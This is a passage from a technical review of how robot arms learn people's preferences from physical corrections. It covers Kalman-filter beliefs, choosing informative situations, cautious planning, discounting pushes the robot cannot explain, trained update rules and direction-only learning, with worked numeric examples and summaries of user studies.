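The first use of the covariance is to find situations where the robot would learn a lot from a correction. The new P doesn't depend on the push, so the robot can compute it in advance for every available situation. Losey and O'Malley have the robot choose the situation that makes P smallest, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

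For example, the robot may have a variance of 0.01 for the laptop and 1 for the table. In a layout where only the laptop is near the path, a correction would reduce the laptop variance to 0.0096 and leave the table variance at 1, giving a norm of 1.00. In a second layout, where only the table is near the path, the norm would be 0.20, so the robot chooses that one.

Losey and O'Malley's simulated examples follow this pattern. When the laptop was too far from the robot's path, small corrections didn't change the laptop feature and the robot couldn't learn from them. The best starting point was between the laptop and the table when the robot was equally unsure about both, and closer to the table when it was less sure about the table.

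A robot in someone's home can choose little besides its own starting position. Losey and O'Malley suggest virtual environments, where the robot can also place objects such as a laptop anywhere. The criterion also treats all uncertainty equally, so a robot might use a correction to learn about a weight that would never change its path, simply because that weight's variance was large.

In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot draws several possible sets of weights from its belief and plans the best path for each. It then shows the person the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. An outer search varies the environment, for example by moving objects on a table, to find the scene where the comparison is most informative. Because each path is best under some plausible set of weights, the questions concern differences that would affect what the robot does.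 In simulations and a user study, the method learned rewards more accurately and from fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants reported less mental effort. However, participants compared paths and did not push a robot arm.

Some robots ask about what they do not know. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) worked with full demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot the whole task. They reasoned that a feature the person was paying attention to should vary little between demonstrations. A feature that varies a lot is ambiguous, because the person may not care about it or may have been too busy with something else. The robot names the ambiguous features in a sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with those features in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more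 informative demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after only watching the robot.

Applying this to pushes would take some care. A person pushes the robot because something is wrong, so the features of the corrected paths depend partly on the robot's mistakes. A distance may vary from push to push because of where the robot went, rather than because the person ignored that distance.

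### Planning with doubt

Once the person stops correcting the robot, the robot can also use the covariance to plan its path. If it is still uncertain how the person feels about the table, it can choose a path for which that preference matters less.

Losey and O'Malley use the best estimate and the covariance to build a small set of candidate weights. The set contains the estimate and two candidates for each feature, one a typical error above the estimate and the other a typical error below, so two features give five candidates. When errors in the weights are correlated, a candidate can shift several weights at once. The cautious robot finds each path's lowest score under any candidate, then takes the path whose lowest score is highest.

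For example, suppose a robot can carry the cup across the table or around it, and the two routes are otherwise equal. The robot estimates the weight on crossing at 0.2, so the person seems to like that route slightly. The variance is 0.2, which makes the typical error about 0.45. Going around scores 0 whatever the weight is. Crossing scores 0.2 on the best estimate but −0.25 in the worst case, so the cautious robot goes around. If more corrections had lowered the variance to 0.01, crossing would score 0.1 in the worst case and the robot would cross.

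The result depends on how the designer defined the feature. If the designer had instead used distance from the table, with 0 for crossing and 1 for going around, the same belief would give a weight of −0.2 with the same typical error. Crossing would then score 0 under every candidate, and going around would score −0.65 in the worst case. The "cautious" robot would carry the coffee across the table, although neither the person nor the robot's uncertainty has changed. In both versions the robot favours the path with less of the uncertain feature, which is safe only if having none of the feature is safe. Scoring every path relative to one reference path removes the dependence on the feature's definition, but then the designer must choose a safe reference path.

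Finding the path with the best worst case is also hard for an arm with many joints. Losey and O'Malley therefore reverse the two steps. The robot first finds the best path for each candidate, then picks the candidate whose best path scores lowest and follows that path. This is much easier to compute, but the robot plans for a single pessimistic guess, and the path may do badly under the other candidates.

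In the simulated examples, a cautious robot with little uncertainty took almost the same path as an ordinary one. With more uncertainty, it kept away from the laptop and the table. When it was uncertain only about the table, it changed its behaviour mainly around the table. These examples illustrate the method but don't measure whether people are better off with a cautious robot, which may take long detours around objects nobody minds it passing near.

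### How much the filter helps

Losey and O'Malley compared three simulated robots that had to learn whether to carry coffee over a laptop and across a table. The first used the older rule with the same learning rate for both weights. The second used the Kalman filter. The third used the filter and also chose its own situations from a set of 48, which differed in where the robot started and where the laptop and table were. The first two received situations at random, and Losey and O'Malley ran each 100 times. They ran the third only once because its choices involve no chance.

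At each step, the researchers set the older rule's learning rate to the filter's average gain, so the comparison was about how the robots divided their learning between the two weights, not which robot learned faster overall.

The simulated person's corrections did not have the Gaussian error that the filter assumes. At each correction, the person found the point on the robot's path furthest from where they wanted it and moved only that point closer. Even so, both robots with the filter ended up with more accurate weights and better paths than the robot with the older rule. Choosing situations helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other badly.

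That last test favoured the filter because the starting variances correctly indicated which weight to distrust. The true weights were 1 and −1, and the robot started with estimates of 0.9 and 0 and variances of 0.01 and 1, so each estimate was wrong by exactly one typical error. Real designers can choose the wrong variances. If the weight with a variance of 0.01 had been the mistaken one, the filter in the earlier example would have needed 25 pushes to correct half the error, and its variance would have shrunk with each push.

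The simulated person's errors were also mild. Their corrections fell short of the ideal path but never aimed in the wrong direction, as they would if the person always dragged the cup towards themselves. The simulations show that the filter can tolerate incomplete corrections in a problem with two features. No people took part, so the simulations leave open how well the filter's variances would match its errors with a real person.

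### Other ways to hold a belief

A Gaussian belief takes little memory. For ten weights, the robot stores only ten estimates and the 55 distinct entries of the covariance matrix. But a Gaussian has only one peak. If the evidence indicates that the person cares about either the laptop or the table but not both, the Gaussian peaks in between. The robot then plans as if the person cared a little about each, which its own evidence rules out.

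A finite list of candidates can represent "one or the other" by giving each option a probability of one half. This works well when the unknown is small. To infer which spot on a table a person was steering towards, Wang and Fitzgerald score all 2,501 points on a one-centimetre grid measuring 40 by 60 centimetres. Merker and colleagues list every subset of features that the demonstrations might have neglected. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so they use a language model to concentrate the prior on the subsets people are likely to care about.

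The robot can also store the region of weights that are still possible. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), each correction gives a direction, and the robot discards the weights that are inconsistent with it. This method is simple and needs no error model, but a single mistaken correction can permanently remove the correct weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce that risk in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* by collecting people's comparisons in batches and using a vote within each batch to make a deliberately conservative cut.

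Sampling can represent beliefs of any shape. Tung and colleagues use a Metropolis algorithm, which moves through the possible weights and takes more steps where the probability is higher. The weights it visits together represent the robot's belief. The method is slow because the algorithm must take many steps after each new piece of evidence.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, measured how long it takes to track uncertainty when the reward is a neural network. A covariance matrix for all the network's parameters would be enormous, so they run an extended Kalman filter on only 200 combinations of parameters. Their filter was more than 40 times as fast as a sampling method and about five times as fast as training several networks. Much of the speedup comes from updating on only the newest answer, while the other methods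 go back over all the earlier ones. On the task where Zhou and Biyik checked calibration, the filter's predicted probabilities also matched the actual frequencies best. The filter learned from 60 comparisons per task, and in the main experiments a computer supplied the answers. When the answers came from many different people, none of the methods did well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to the mixture of preferences. A single-peaked belief is poorly suited to such a mixture.

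In recent work on pushes, Abi Nader and colleagues update the weights with what they call a Kalman-style rule, but they set the variance of each weight from what the person has just said. If someone pushes the arm and says "stay away from the laptop", the variance is large for the laptop weight and small for the others, so the correction mainly changes the laptop weight. The robot sets the variances afresh at each correction, so they do not record how much it has learned. After twenty remarks about the laptop, it is as ready to change that weight as it was after the first.

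Mehta and Losey measure the robot's uncertainty by how much three neural networks disagree. They train the networks on the same demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, but start each from different random parameters. Where the networks rank two paths differently, the robot treats the answer as unknown and can ask the person to choose. The best questions are those for which each network predicts an answer with high confidence but the predictions differ. If two networks predict with certainty that the person prefers the first path and the third predicts with certainty that they prefer the second, the person's answer provides 0.92 bits of information out of a possible 1. If all three networks give each path a 50% chance of being preferred, the answer provides no information, because it would fit every network equally well.

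The robot uses this disagreement only to choose questions. When it plans, it adds up the rewards from the three networks, so it can still choose a path that one network scores very badly. A designer who wanted a more cautious robot could use the lowest of the three scores instead.

In tests with simulated people and a real arm, Mehta and Losey compared their method, which needs no list of features, with two that learn weights for known features. When the robot had all the relevant features, their method did as well as the others on one task and worse than at least one of them on two. When a feature was missing, their method matched or beat both. When 15 people taught an arm, their method came closer to the intended path than two of three imitation-learning methods on every task, and closer than all three on one. None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of using three networks instead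 of one.

Agreement among the networks is weak evidence that they are right. All three learn from the same few corrections, so they can share a mistake, as Ngui and colleagues' networks did when they all learned to avoid the cup. Similarly, a Gaussian or a finite list spreads probability only over the explanations the designer allowed for, and those probabilities add up to one even when none of the explanations fits the push.

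## How can a robot discount a push that is accidental or that it cannot explain?

Suppose the coffee robot has features for the laptop and for height above the table, but none for the tilt of the cup. The cup begins to tip, and the person at the desk twists the gripper to level it, which also lowers the cup a little. Because the robot's weights cover only the laptop and the height, it concludes that the person wants the cup lower.

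Other kinds of push can lead to the same mistake. The person might knock the arm with an elbow while reaching for a pen, or press the cup downwards while trying to push it away from the laptop. Each time, the robot measures a force and a drop in height, but it should ignore the knock and learn something from the clumsy push. The robot should take the twist as a sign that a feature is missing, because the person will keep twisting until the cup stays level.

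Force sensing can help with the knock, because a collision tends to be short and abrupt, while a hand steering the arm usually stays on it longer. A designer could train a classifier on labelled contacts and drop likely collisions before the robot learns from them. This filter would be unreliable on quick, hard shoves, which people also give on purpose, and it would not catch the twist, which is as deliberate as any other correction. To catch the twist, the robot has to check how well its own explanations fit the push.

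### Allowing for random pushes

The simplest statistical guard is a mixture. The designer assumes that a push follows the usual observation model with probability 1 − ε and is random with probability ε:

P(push | θ) = (1 − ε) · P_model(push | θ) + ε · P_random(push)

The random part is the same for every θ, so it adds the same amount to every likelihood. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the random density is 0.1. Under the usual model, a push has a likelihood of 0.2 if the person cares about the laptop and 0.001 if they don't, a ratio of 200 to 1. In the mixture, the likelihoods become 0.19 and 0.0109, and the ratio falls to about 17 to 1.

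The mixture matters most when no hypothesis explains the push well. If the likelihoods under two hypotheses are 0.001 and 0.00001, the usual model still treats the push as 100 to 1 evidence for the first, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. In the mixture, the likelihoods become 0.0109 and 0.010009, a ratio of about 1.09 to 1, so the push hardly changes the robot's belief.

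This protection also slows learning from intentional corrections. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.01 that the person cares about the laptop. Without the mixture, one push with evidence of 200 to 1 would raise that to 0.67. With it, one push raises it to 0.15 and a second to 0.75, so someone with an unusual preference has to repeat the correction.

The mixture also evaluates each push separately. Elbow knocks support one explanation about as often as another, so their small effects roughly cancel over time. But the twists that level the cup all support the same wrong explanation. Each twist supports it by 1.09 to 1, so about 27 twists are enough to make the robot favour it by 10 to 1.

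### Inferring β along with the weights

In work first presented in 2018 and extended in 2020, Bobu and colleagues let the robot work out for itself how far to trust what the person does. They use the rationality coefficient β from the noisily rational model, which designers normally fix in advance. Their robot treats β as a second unknown and keeps a joint belief over θ and β:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(u_h | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

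If some θ makes the push look like a good choice, the robot shifts probability toward that θ combined with a high β. If none does, it shifts probability toward low values of β. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence.

Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the weights, so values of β are comparable only if every weight vector θ has the same length. Otherwise, a low β might mean that the robot can't explain the push, or only that the weights are large.

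When β is zero, every push is equally probable under every θ. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each θ by the same number. That number cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, so the push does not change the robot's belief about the weights.

A small example shows how this affects the twist. The robot assumes that the person cares either only about the laptop or only about keeping the cup low, and that β is either 0 or 3. All four combinations start out equally probable. The person can push left, away from the laptop, which gains 1 on the laptop feature; push down, which gains 1 on the table feature; push right, which gains nothing; or twist, which gains 0.3 on the table feature as a side effect. With β at 3, a twist has a probability of 0.10 if the person cares about keeping the cup low and 0.04 if they care about the laptop. With β at 0, its probability is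 0.25 in both cases.

| How the robot handles β | Probability of "table" after one twist | After three twists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Inferred afresh for each push | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Inferred once for all the pushes | 0.54 | 0.51 |

In the last row, after three twists, the robot assigns a probability of 97 per cent to β being 0 and reverses most of what it learned from the first twist. Repetition now helps the robot, whereas it made the simple mixture fail.

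However, confidence that carries over can make the robot learn less from good pushes. If the person next gives a clear push to the left, the robot in the last row raises its probability for the laptop only to 0.50, while the robot that infers β afresh reaches 0.69. Carrying β over makes sense for a lasting problem, such as a missing feature, and inferring it afresh makes sense for a single bump.

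Bobu and colleagues treat full demonstrations differently from corrections. They carry the joint belief, including β, from each demonstration to the next. In one test, 12 people guided an arm past a laptop, and 10 of the demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights. When the robot pooled all 12, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration, because two people had guided the arm too close to the laptop. The right weights were still the most probable.

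With corrections, the robot estimates β anew for each push and carries over only its estimate of θ. Ten pushes in a row that it could not explain therefore don't make it more likely to discount the eleventh. It also doesn't reconsider a push it has discounted, even though the next push sometimes makes sense of the earlier one.

How a robot should respond to low confidence depends on its job. If the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ, a robot sharing a task with someone can stop and ask what they meant, while a robot doing a task for someone who occasionally corrects it can ignore the push and carry on. Bobu and colleagues suggest both responses, but their experiments with corrections test only a robot that learns less from such a push.

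### A shortcut for use during a push

With demonstrations, the robot could do its calculations afterwards, on a grid of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β. Such a grid grows too fast with the number of features for a robot to search while it responds to someone holding its arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, without using θ, and then update θ.

To separate the two, they assume that the person first decides what features the new path should have and then finds a push that produces them. Once the features are settled, the only remaining question is how efficiently the person got there. The robot searches for the gentlest push, u*, that would have produced the same features, and compares it with the real one:

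β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints) and λ is the weight on effort. The more effort the person seems to have wasted, the lower the estimate.

Suppose λ is 1 and the robot has a feature only for height. The person presses down on the arm with a squared effort of 5, when 4 would have lowered it just as far. The wasted effort is 1 and β̂ is 3.5. If the person instead shoves the arm sideways with a squared effort of 100 and it happens to drop by the same amount, the wasted effort is 96 and β̂ is about 0.04. The shove is a poor way to lower the cup, so the person was probably doing something else.

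The robot then has to decide what counts as low. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded how β̂ was distributed when the robot had the relevant feature and when it did not. They did this separately for each feature. From these records the robot works out the probability that a new push is one it can explain, and scales its update accordingly:

new θ = old θ + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

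This is the update rule from the start of the report with one extra factor, w, which is the probability that the robot's features explain the push, given β̂ and the size of the change in features. In the coffee example, the push raised the weight on distance from 0 to 0.8. With w at 0.1, the same push would raise the weight to only 0.08.

This is again a mixture, in which explained pushes follow the noisily rational model and unexplained ones scatter the features at random around those of the robot's current plan. It improves on the simple version by making the probability of the random case depend on evidence about the particular push.

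The designer has to choose how widely the random features scatter. If the scatter is extremely wide or extremely narrow, the random explanation becomes negligible, w goes to 1, and the robot learns from every push. Bobu and colleagues have no automatic way to tune the scatter, so they check that pushes they know the robot cannot explain barely change the weights.

Besides the estimate of β, replanning time also limits how much of a push the robot uses. The robot was meant to update 60 times a second, but the path planner takes longer than a sixtieth of a second. Once the robot registers a push, it ignores further forces until it has a new path.

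### Tests with people

Bobu and colleagues tested whether β̂ separates the two kinds of push by having 12 people each correct a seven-jointed arm during a task. They asked people to use one push per run to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn from the pushes during these runs. Afterwards the researchers recalculated β̂ for the recorded pushes while giving the robot different subsets of the features, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another.

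β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). For unexplained pushes it stayed close to zero. For explained pushes it averaged higher but varied widely, which the researchers put down to differences in how well people pushed. A clumsy push about a known feature can therefore get a low score too, and the robot will then ignore someone it could have understood. The case study also confirmed that the problem is real: unexplained pushes changed the known features by a noticeable amount, and a robot with a fixed β would have learned from those changes.

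A second group of 12 people then taught the arm while it learned. In two of the four tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants first watched the path they were supposed to teach, then did every task with both a fixed β and an estimated one, without knowing how either method worked.

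When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret, measured as the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the right path (p = 0.001). The weights also changed less. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly, so estimating β did not noticeably interfere with ordinary teaching. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β.

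But participants did not rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because a robot without a feature for the angle of the cup can't learn to hold it upright, however well it judges the push. It can only avoid making its behaviour around the table worse. The calibration data also came from the same arm and kinds of correction, so the study doesn't show how well the thresholds would transfer to a different robot or chore.

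### When a missing feature passes for noise

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge what may be their method's biggest limitation. The person may want something the robot has no feature for, but the features it does have may still explain the push fairly well. The robot then mistakes the small mismatch for ordinary imprecision and learns the wrong thing with high confidence.

They saw this happen with demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot had features only for efficiency, the table and the laptop. In one layout, β came out low for every set of weights, as it should. In another, some people avoided their bodies by a route that also took the cup well clear of the laptop. From one of these demonstrations the robot inferred, with a high β, that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people in the same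 layout ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that missed their bodies, and β stayed low. The mistake could not have been detected from the detour itself, only from a demonstration by someone who happened to take a different route.

Giving the robot more features makes the problem harder to detect. With enough features, some combination will fit almost any single push, so the robot needs many pushes in varied situations to tell that no one combination fits them all. That is difficult for a robot learning from corrections, because it gets only a few pushes per task and, in this method, doesn't carry β from one to the next.

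The opposite error also occurred. The robot's feature for closeness to the table added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path by that measure drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed natural to them, so single demonstrations looked noisy and the robot couldn't clearly identify what they wanted. Pooling all 12 demonstrations gave the right answer. The robot did have a feature for closeness to the table, but the designer's formula for it didn't match what people had in mind.

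A low β therefore has several possible causes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a poor model of how people push. For example, an arm that resists sideways movement may make every sideways correction look inefficient, and asking the person for a new feature wouldn't fix that.

### Training the update rule

Another drawback of discounting is that a robot that ignores clumsy pushes may never learn anything from someone whose pushes are all clumsy. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, raise this objection to estimating β. They instead change the update rule so that imperfect pushes still move the weights in the right direction.

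They begin with a condition for learning to succeed. After each push, the robot's weights should be closer to the person's true weights than they were before. Call the error e (the true weights minus the robot's current ones), the learning rate α and the direction of the update g. The squared error shrinks whenever

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

With a single weight and an error of 1, this means the step αg must lie between 0 and 2. A step of 0.5 halves the error. A step of 2.5 goes in the right direction but overshoots, leaving an error of 1.5 on the other side. Someone who pushes too hard can therefore make a robot alternate between avoiding an object and approaching it.

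The designer can't check the condition while the robot is working, because e depends on the true weights. Mehta and colleagues therefore train a correction term in advance, on simulated people. The computer draws a set of true weights from a prior, finds the action that would teach those weights best under the original rule, and adds random error to that action. Over many such examples, a neural network learns a term to add to g that makes the left-hand side of the condition as negative as possible. The added term can't be longer than g, so the network can cancel, double or bend a step but can't reverse it.

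Training pulls the robot towards preferences the designer thinks likely. In one example, the person wants the robot either to avoid a laptop or to go straight past it. Under the original rule, the robot could learn opposite lessons from two nearly identical pushes. After training, it learns to avoid the laptop from a whole region of pushes and to ignore the laptop from the opposite region.

Mehta and colleagues compared the trained rule with plain gradient learning, with changing one weight at a time and with Bobu's method. They simulated 100 people correcting an arm near a cup and a plate, and 250 drivers whose intentions a robot car had to infer. When the simulated people behaved much as they had in training, the trained rule did significantly better than the other three methods in both settings. With more noise and bias, its regret in the arm task rose but stayed lower than the others',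 while its advantage in the driving task disappeared. When the prior was wrong, it did about as well as the other methods in both settings.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher on it. They spent less time correcting the arm when it used the trained rule than when it used one-at-a-time learning or Bobu's method, and the trained rule ended with lower regret. They also found it more intuitive. Some people gave up after a few corrections with the other two methods.

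The prior probably explains much of the result. It contained three or four likely sets of preferences, including the correct ones for two of the three tasks. A robot choosing from a short list needs far less information from each push than one that might have to learn any preferences at all. The other two methods had no such list, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of the trained rule from that of the extra information. A comparison with a Bayesian robot that had the same prior would have been fairer.

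The designer also needs a model of the mistakes people make. Mehta and colleagues report that the method still beat the others with a good prior and a poor model of people, or with a good model and no prior. However, a robot with a strong correction term can become hard to teach if the person wants something that isn't on the list. They recommend a smaller correction when neither the prior nor the model is reliable. The method also doesn't flag pushes that make no sense, so the designer can't use it to find out that a feature is missing.

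### Using only the direction of a push

If people often push too hard or too gently, a robot could ignore how hard they push. Jin, Murphey and colleagues, in *Learning From Human Directional Corrections* (2022), assume only that a correction points in a direction that would improve the robot's motion. This can be any direction within 90 degrees of the best one.

The robot then discards every set of weights under which the push would not have been an improvement. This cut always passes through the robot's current guess, so it removes a large part of the remaining region if the guess is near the middle. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region as the guess. With r weights, each cut then removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, so with four weights, at most 6 per cent of the original region is left after ten corrections.

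They tested the method with 17 people and two computer games. In one, a simulated arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and in the other, a drone had to fly through a gate. The comparison method used the standard update rule and measured the strength of a correction by how long the person held down a key.

| | Direction only | Direction and strength |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: rounds completed | 98% | 80% |
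| Arm: corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Drone: rounds completed | 94% | 82% |
| Drone: corrections per successful round | 3.3 | 12.2 |

Strength evidently hurt more than it helped here. But a key press is an unusually clean signal, because the "left" key always means exactly left, whereas a hand pushing a real robot arm left also twists it, lowers it and drags it closer. How long someone holds a key may also be a poorer guide to what they want than how hard they push.

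The robot never restores values it has cut. Suppose a single weight lies between 0 and 1 and its true value is 0.6. The robot guesses 0.5, and a correct push indicates a higher value. It then guesses 0.75, and the person accidentally bumps the arm in the direction that also means "higher". The robot now keeps only the values between 0.75 and 1. Every later push indicates a lower value, so its guesses approach 0.75 as the remaining range shrinks. A Bayesian robot would have recovered, because the bump would only have lowered the probability of 0.6, and later pushes could have raised it again.

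To guard against this, Jin and colleagues require the person's corrections to be right only on average, and the robot can average several before it makes a cut. If one push in five points the wrong way and all are equally strong, ten cuts from single pushes have an 89 per cent chance of excluding the correct weights. Averaging five pushes for each cut lowers that to 45 per cent, but the person has to push 50 times instead of 10. Averaging fails when people's aims conflict. If the person steers the drone round the left of an obstacle on one attempt and round the right on the next, the two sensible corrections may together rule out every set of weights that would work.

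The robot can sometimes notice afterwards that something went wrong. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, where the robot learns limits on safe motion instead of a reward, the designer first sets an upper and a lower bound for each weight. If the true weights lie outside those bounds, the corrections drive the robot's guess to the edge of the permitted region, so a guess that ends up there is a sign that the bounds exclude the true weights. In a test with a simulated pendulum, the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but the bounds only went up to 0.8. The guess moved steadily to the boundary, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

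This is a useful warning that the bounds are too narrow. It would not have detected the bump in the earlier example, because that guess settled at 0.75, well inside the original bounds. A missing feature is also a harder case than the one tested, because the pendulum's true weights belonged to features the robot had.

### Cuts that tolerate mistakes

In the batch voting of Xie and colleagues, each candidate set of weights gets one vote for every answer in the batch that it agrees with. To allow for wrong answers, the tolerant version keeps even candidates that disagree with a few answers, which strict cutting would remove.

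If a batch has ten answers and the designer allows for two mistakes, the robot keeps every candidate that agrees with at least eight answers. The true weights agree with every correct answer, so the robot will keep them as long as no more than two answers are false. It doesn't have to identify the false answers. However, allowing for mistakes means that each batch rules out fewer candidates, so the robot will probably need more answers.

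Xie and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, replacing the person with a program that compared pairs of movements. They reversed some of the program's answers at random. With the tolerant method, a two-legged walker scored 459 when every answer was correct and 417 when 30 per cent were false. With a standard method for learning from comparisons, its score fell from 444 to 277. On the task of swinging a pole upright, the standard method scored 143 and the tolerant method 138 when every answer was correct. With 30 per cent false, the standard method scored 43 and the tolerant method 111.

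In these tests the designer's allowance for mistakes matched the true rate of false answers, a rate nobody would know with a real person. A separate test on the walker suggests that guessing too high is better than guessing too low. When 20 per cent of the answers were false, allowing for 30 per cent made little difference, but allowing for none clearly hurt performance.

The guarantee also depends on the worst batch, not the average. If each answer has an independent one-in-five chance of being false, a batch of ten will contain more than two false answers about a third of the time. Over ten batches, the true weights would almost certainly be excluded at least once. Allowing for four mistakes per batch reduces the risk to about 3 per cent for each. If the true weights are excluded, the guarantee no longer applies, although nearby weights may produce almost the same behaviour.

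Using the method with pushes instead of comparisons would raise further difficulties. The robot would have to wait for a whole batch before learning anything, but a person who pushes the arm away from a laptop expects it to respond immediately. In the tests, the robot also chose questions on which its surviving candidates disagreed, whereas a person pushes whenever they see something wrong. Most importantly, the vote assumes that false answers are a minority. If someone repeatedly twists the gripper to level a cup and lowers the gripper each time, every push in the batch gives the same false answer about the table, and the true weights get the fewest votes.

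## Why does treating each push as independent evidence mislead the robot?

If someone levels a cup with ten twists that each lower it a little, the robot gets ten pieces of evidence for the same mistake. It counts all ten in full because the standard methods multiply the probabilities of single pushes:

P(ξ_h(1), …, ξ_h(K) | θ) = P(ξ_h(1) | ξ_r(1); θ) × … × P(ξ_h(K) | ξ_r(K); θ)

K is the number of pushes, ξ_h(t) is the intended trajectory for push t, and ξ_r(t) is the robot's plan at that moment. The formula expresses conditional independence.

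Earlier pushes can still affect later ones through the robot's plan. If the first push teaches the robot to keep clear of the laptop, the person has less reason to push again, and the formula accounts for that because ξ_r(2) is the new plan. The formula omits every other link between pushes. For example, a person may make one push only because they intend to follow it with another, or the same hand error may affect consecutive pushes.

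In their 2021 journal derivation, Losey and colleagues assume the pushes are independent when they look for the weights that best explain all the pushes so far. The probability of the pushes is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum with one term for each push. The best estimate is the initial guess plus α times the sum of the feature changes, so the robot can add α times the newest change to its weights and forget the push.

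Without assuming that pushes are independent, the robot would need a normaliser for whole series of pushes. With ten possible pushes at each of five moments, it would have to score 100,000 series for every θ, instead of 50 single pushes. Assuming independence saves enough computation that researchers still do it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, models a correction as a local comparison between the improved path and the robot's own.

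Treating each push as independent evidence can make the robot learn the wrong weights, or learn roughly the right ones with far too much confidence. These errors have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### Two sensible pushes and a wrong conclusion

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* uses the example of the two arms and the bag of groceries to explain the first fault. A simpler version of this example is small enough to work out by hand.

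Each arm is one unit from the goal. Under hypothesis A, the person wants both arms at the goal and the bag in shape, so the reward is the negative of the arms' summed distances to the goal plus twice the gap between the arms. Under hypothesis B, the person doesn't care about the gap. At each step, the person can push either arm forward one unit or do nothing. They push arm 1, then arm 2.

| Step | Choice | Reward under A | Reward under B |
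|---|---|---|---|
| First | **Push arm 1** | −3 | −1 |
| First | Push arm 2 | −3 | −1 |
| First | Do nothing | −2 | −2 |
| Second | **Push arm 2** | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Do nothing | −3 | −1 |
| Second | Push arm 1 past the goal | −6 | −2 |

With β = 1, the first push has a probability of e⁻³/(2e⁻³ + e⁻²) = 0.21 under A and e⁻¹/(2e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.42 under B. If the robot started by giving A and B equal probability, it now gives A a probability of about 33 per cent. The second push has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) = 0.95 under A and 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.67 under B, which raises the probability of A to 42 per cent.

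Both arms are now at the goal and the bag is in shape. Someone who cared about the bag could not have done better with one hand, yet the robot leans towards the view that they don't care. If they do the same with more bags, the robot becomes surer of this wrong answer, because each pair of pushes multiplies the odds that they care (A) by 0.72. The probability of A falls to about 16 per cent after five bags and 3 per cent after ten.

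Trusting the person more makes the error worse. With β at 3, a single pair of pushes lowers the probability of A to 9 per cent, because the model implies that someone who minds the gap would almost never open one. With β at 0.5, the second push slightly outweighs the first, and the probability of A ends at 53 per cent. Real users produced the same pattern with two arms and a bag, where the independent learner's probability for the right preferences sometimes started high and then fell behind as corrections came in.

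Multiplying the probabilities contributes to the robot's error, but most of the error in this example comes from judging each push by the path it leaves behind, as if the person had no plans for the next one. Suppose the robot instead scored the first push by the best result the person could still reach with one more push. Opening the gap would then not count against A, since the next push closes it. The robot would give A a probability of 61 per cent, even if it still multiplied the two probabilities. The Q-value model that Losey and colleagues start from does look ahead, but it assumes that the robot will act optimally after the push, so it cannot represent a person who expects to push again.

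### What the additive update keeps

The short update formula uses no probabilities at run time, so it fails in a different way. Let α be 1, and suppose each arm can stop either at the goal or one unit short. The robot starts with a weight of 0.2 on summed distance, so it slightly prefers to stop short, and a weight of −0.5 on the gap, so it avoids a gap. The push on arm 1 lowers the summed distance from 2 to 1 and raises the gap from 0 to 1. The weights become −0.8 and 0.5, so the robot now favours a gap.

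If the robot keeps the corrected path as its plan, the second push starts where the first one ended. It lowers the distance and the gap by 1 each, and the weights become −1.8 and −0.5. The two changes in the gap have cancelled. This happens in any series where the robot keeps each corrected path, because every intermediate path enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

final θ = initial θ + α(Φ(last path) − Φ(first path))

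A robot that replans between pushes loses this protection. After the first push, with weights of −0.8 and 0.5, the best plan is to bring both arms to the goal, which scores 0, compared with −0.3 for leaving one arm short and −1.6 for leaving both. The robot closes the gap by itself, so the person sees nothing left to correct and the gap weight stays at 0.5. The bag arrives in good shape, but the robot will stretch the next one whenever doing so doesn't lower the rest of its score.

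In general, the robot learns from the total difference between the last path and the first, minus whatever it changed by replanning. The update counts only the person's changes, so if the robot repairs a side effect itself, the weights still reflect that side effect.

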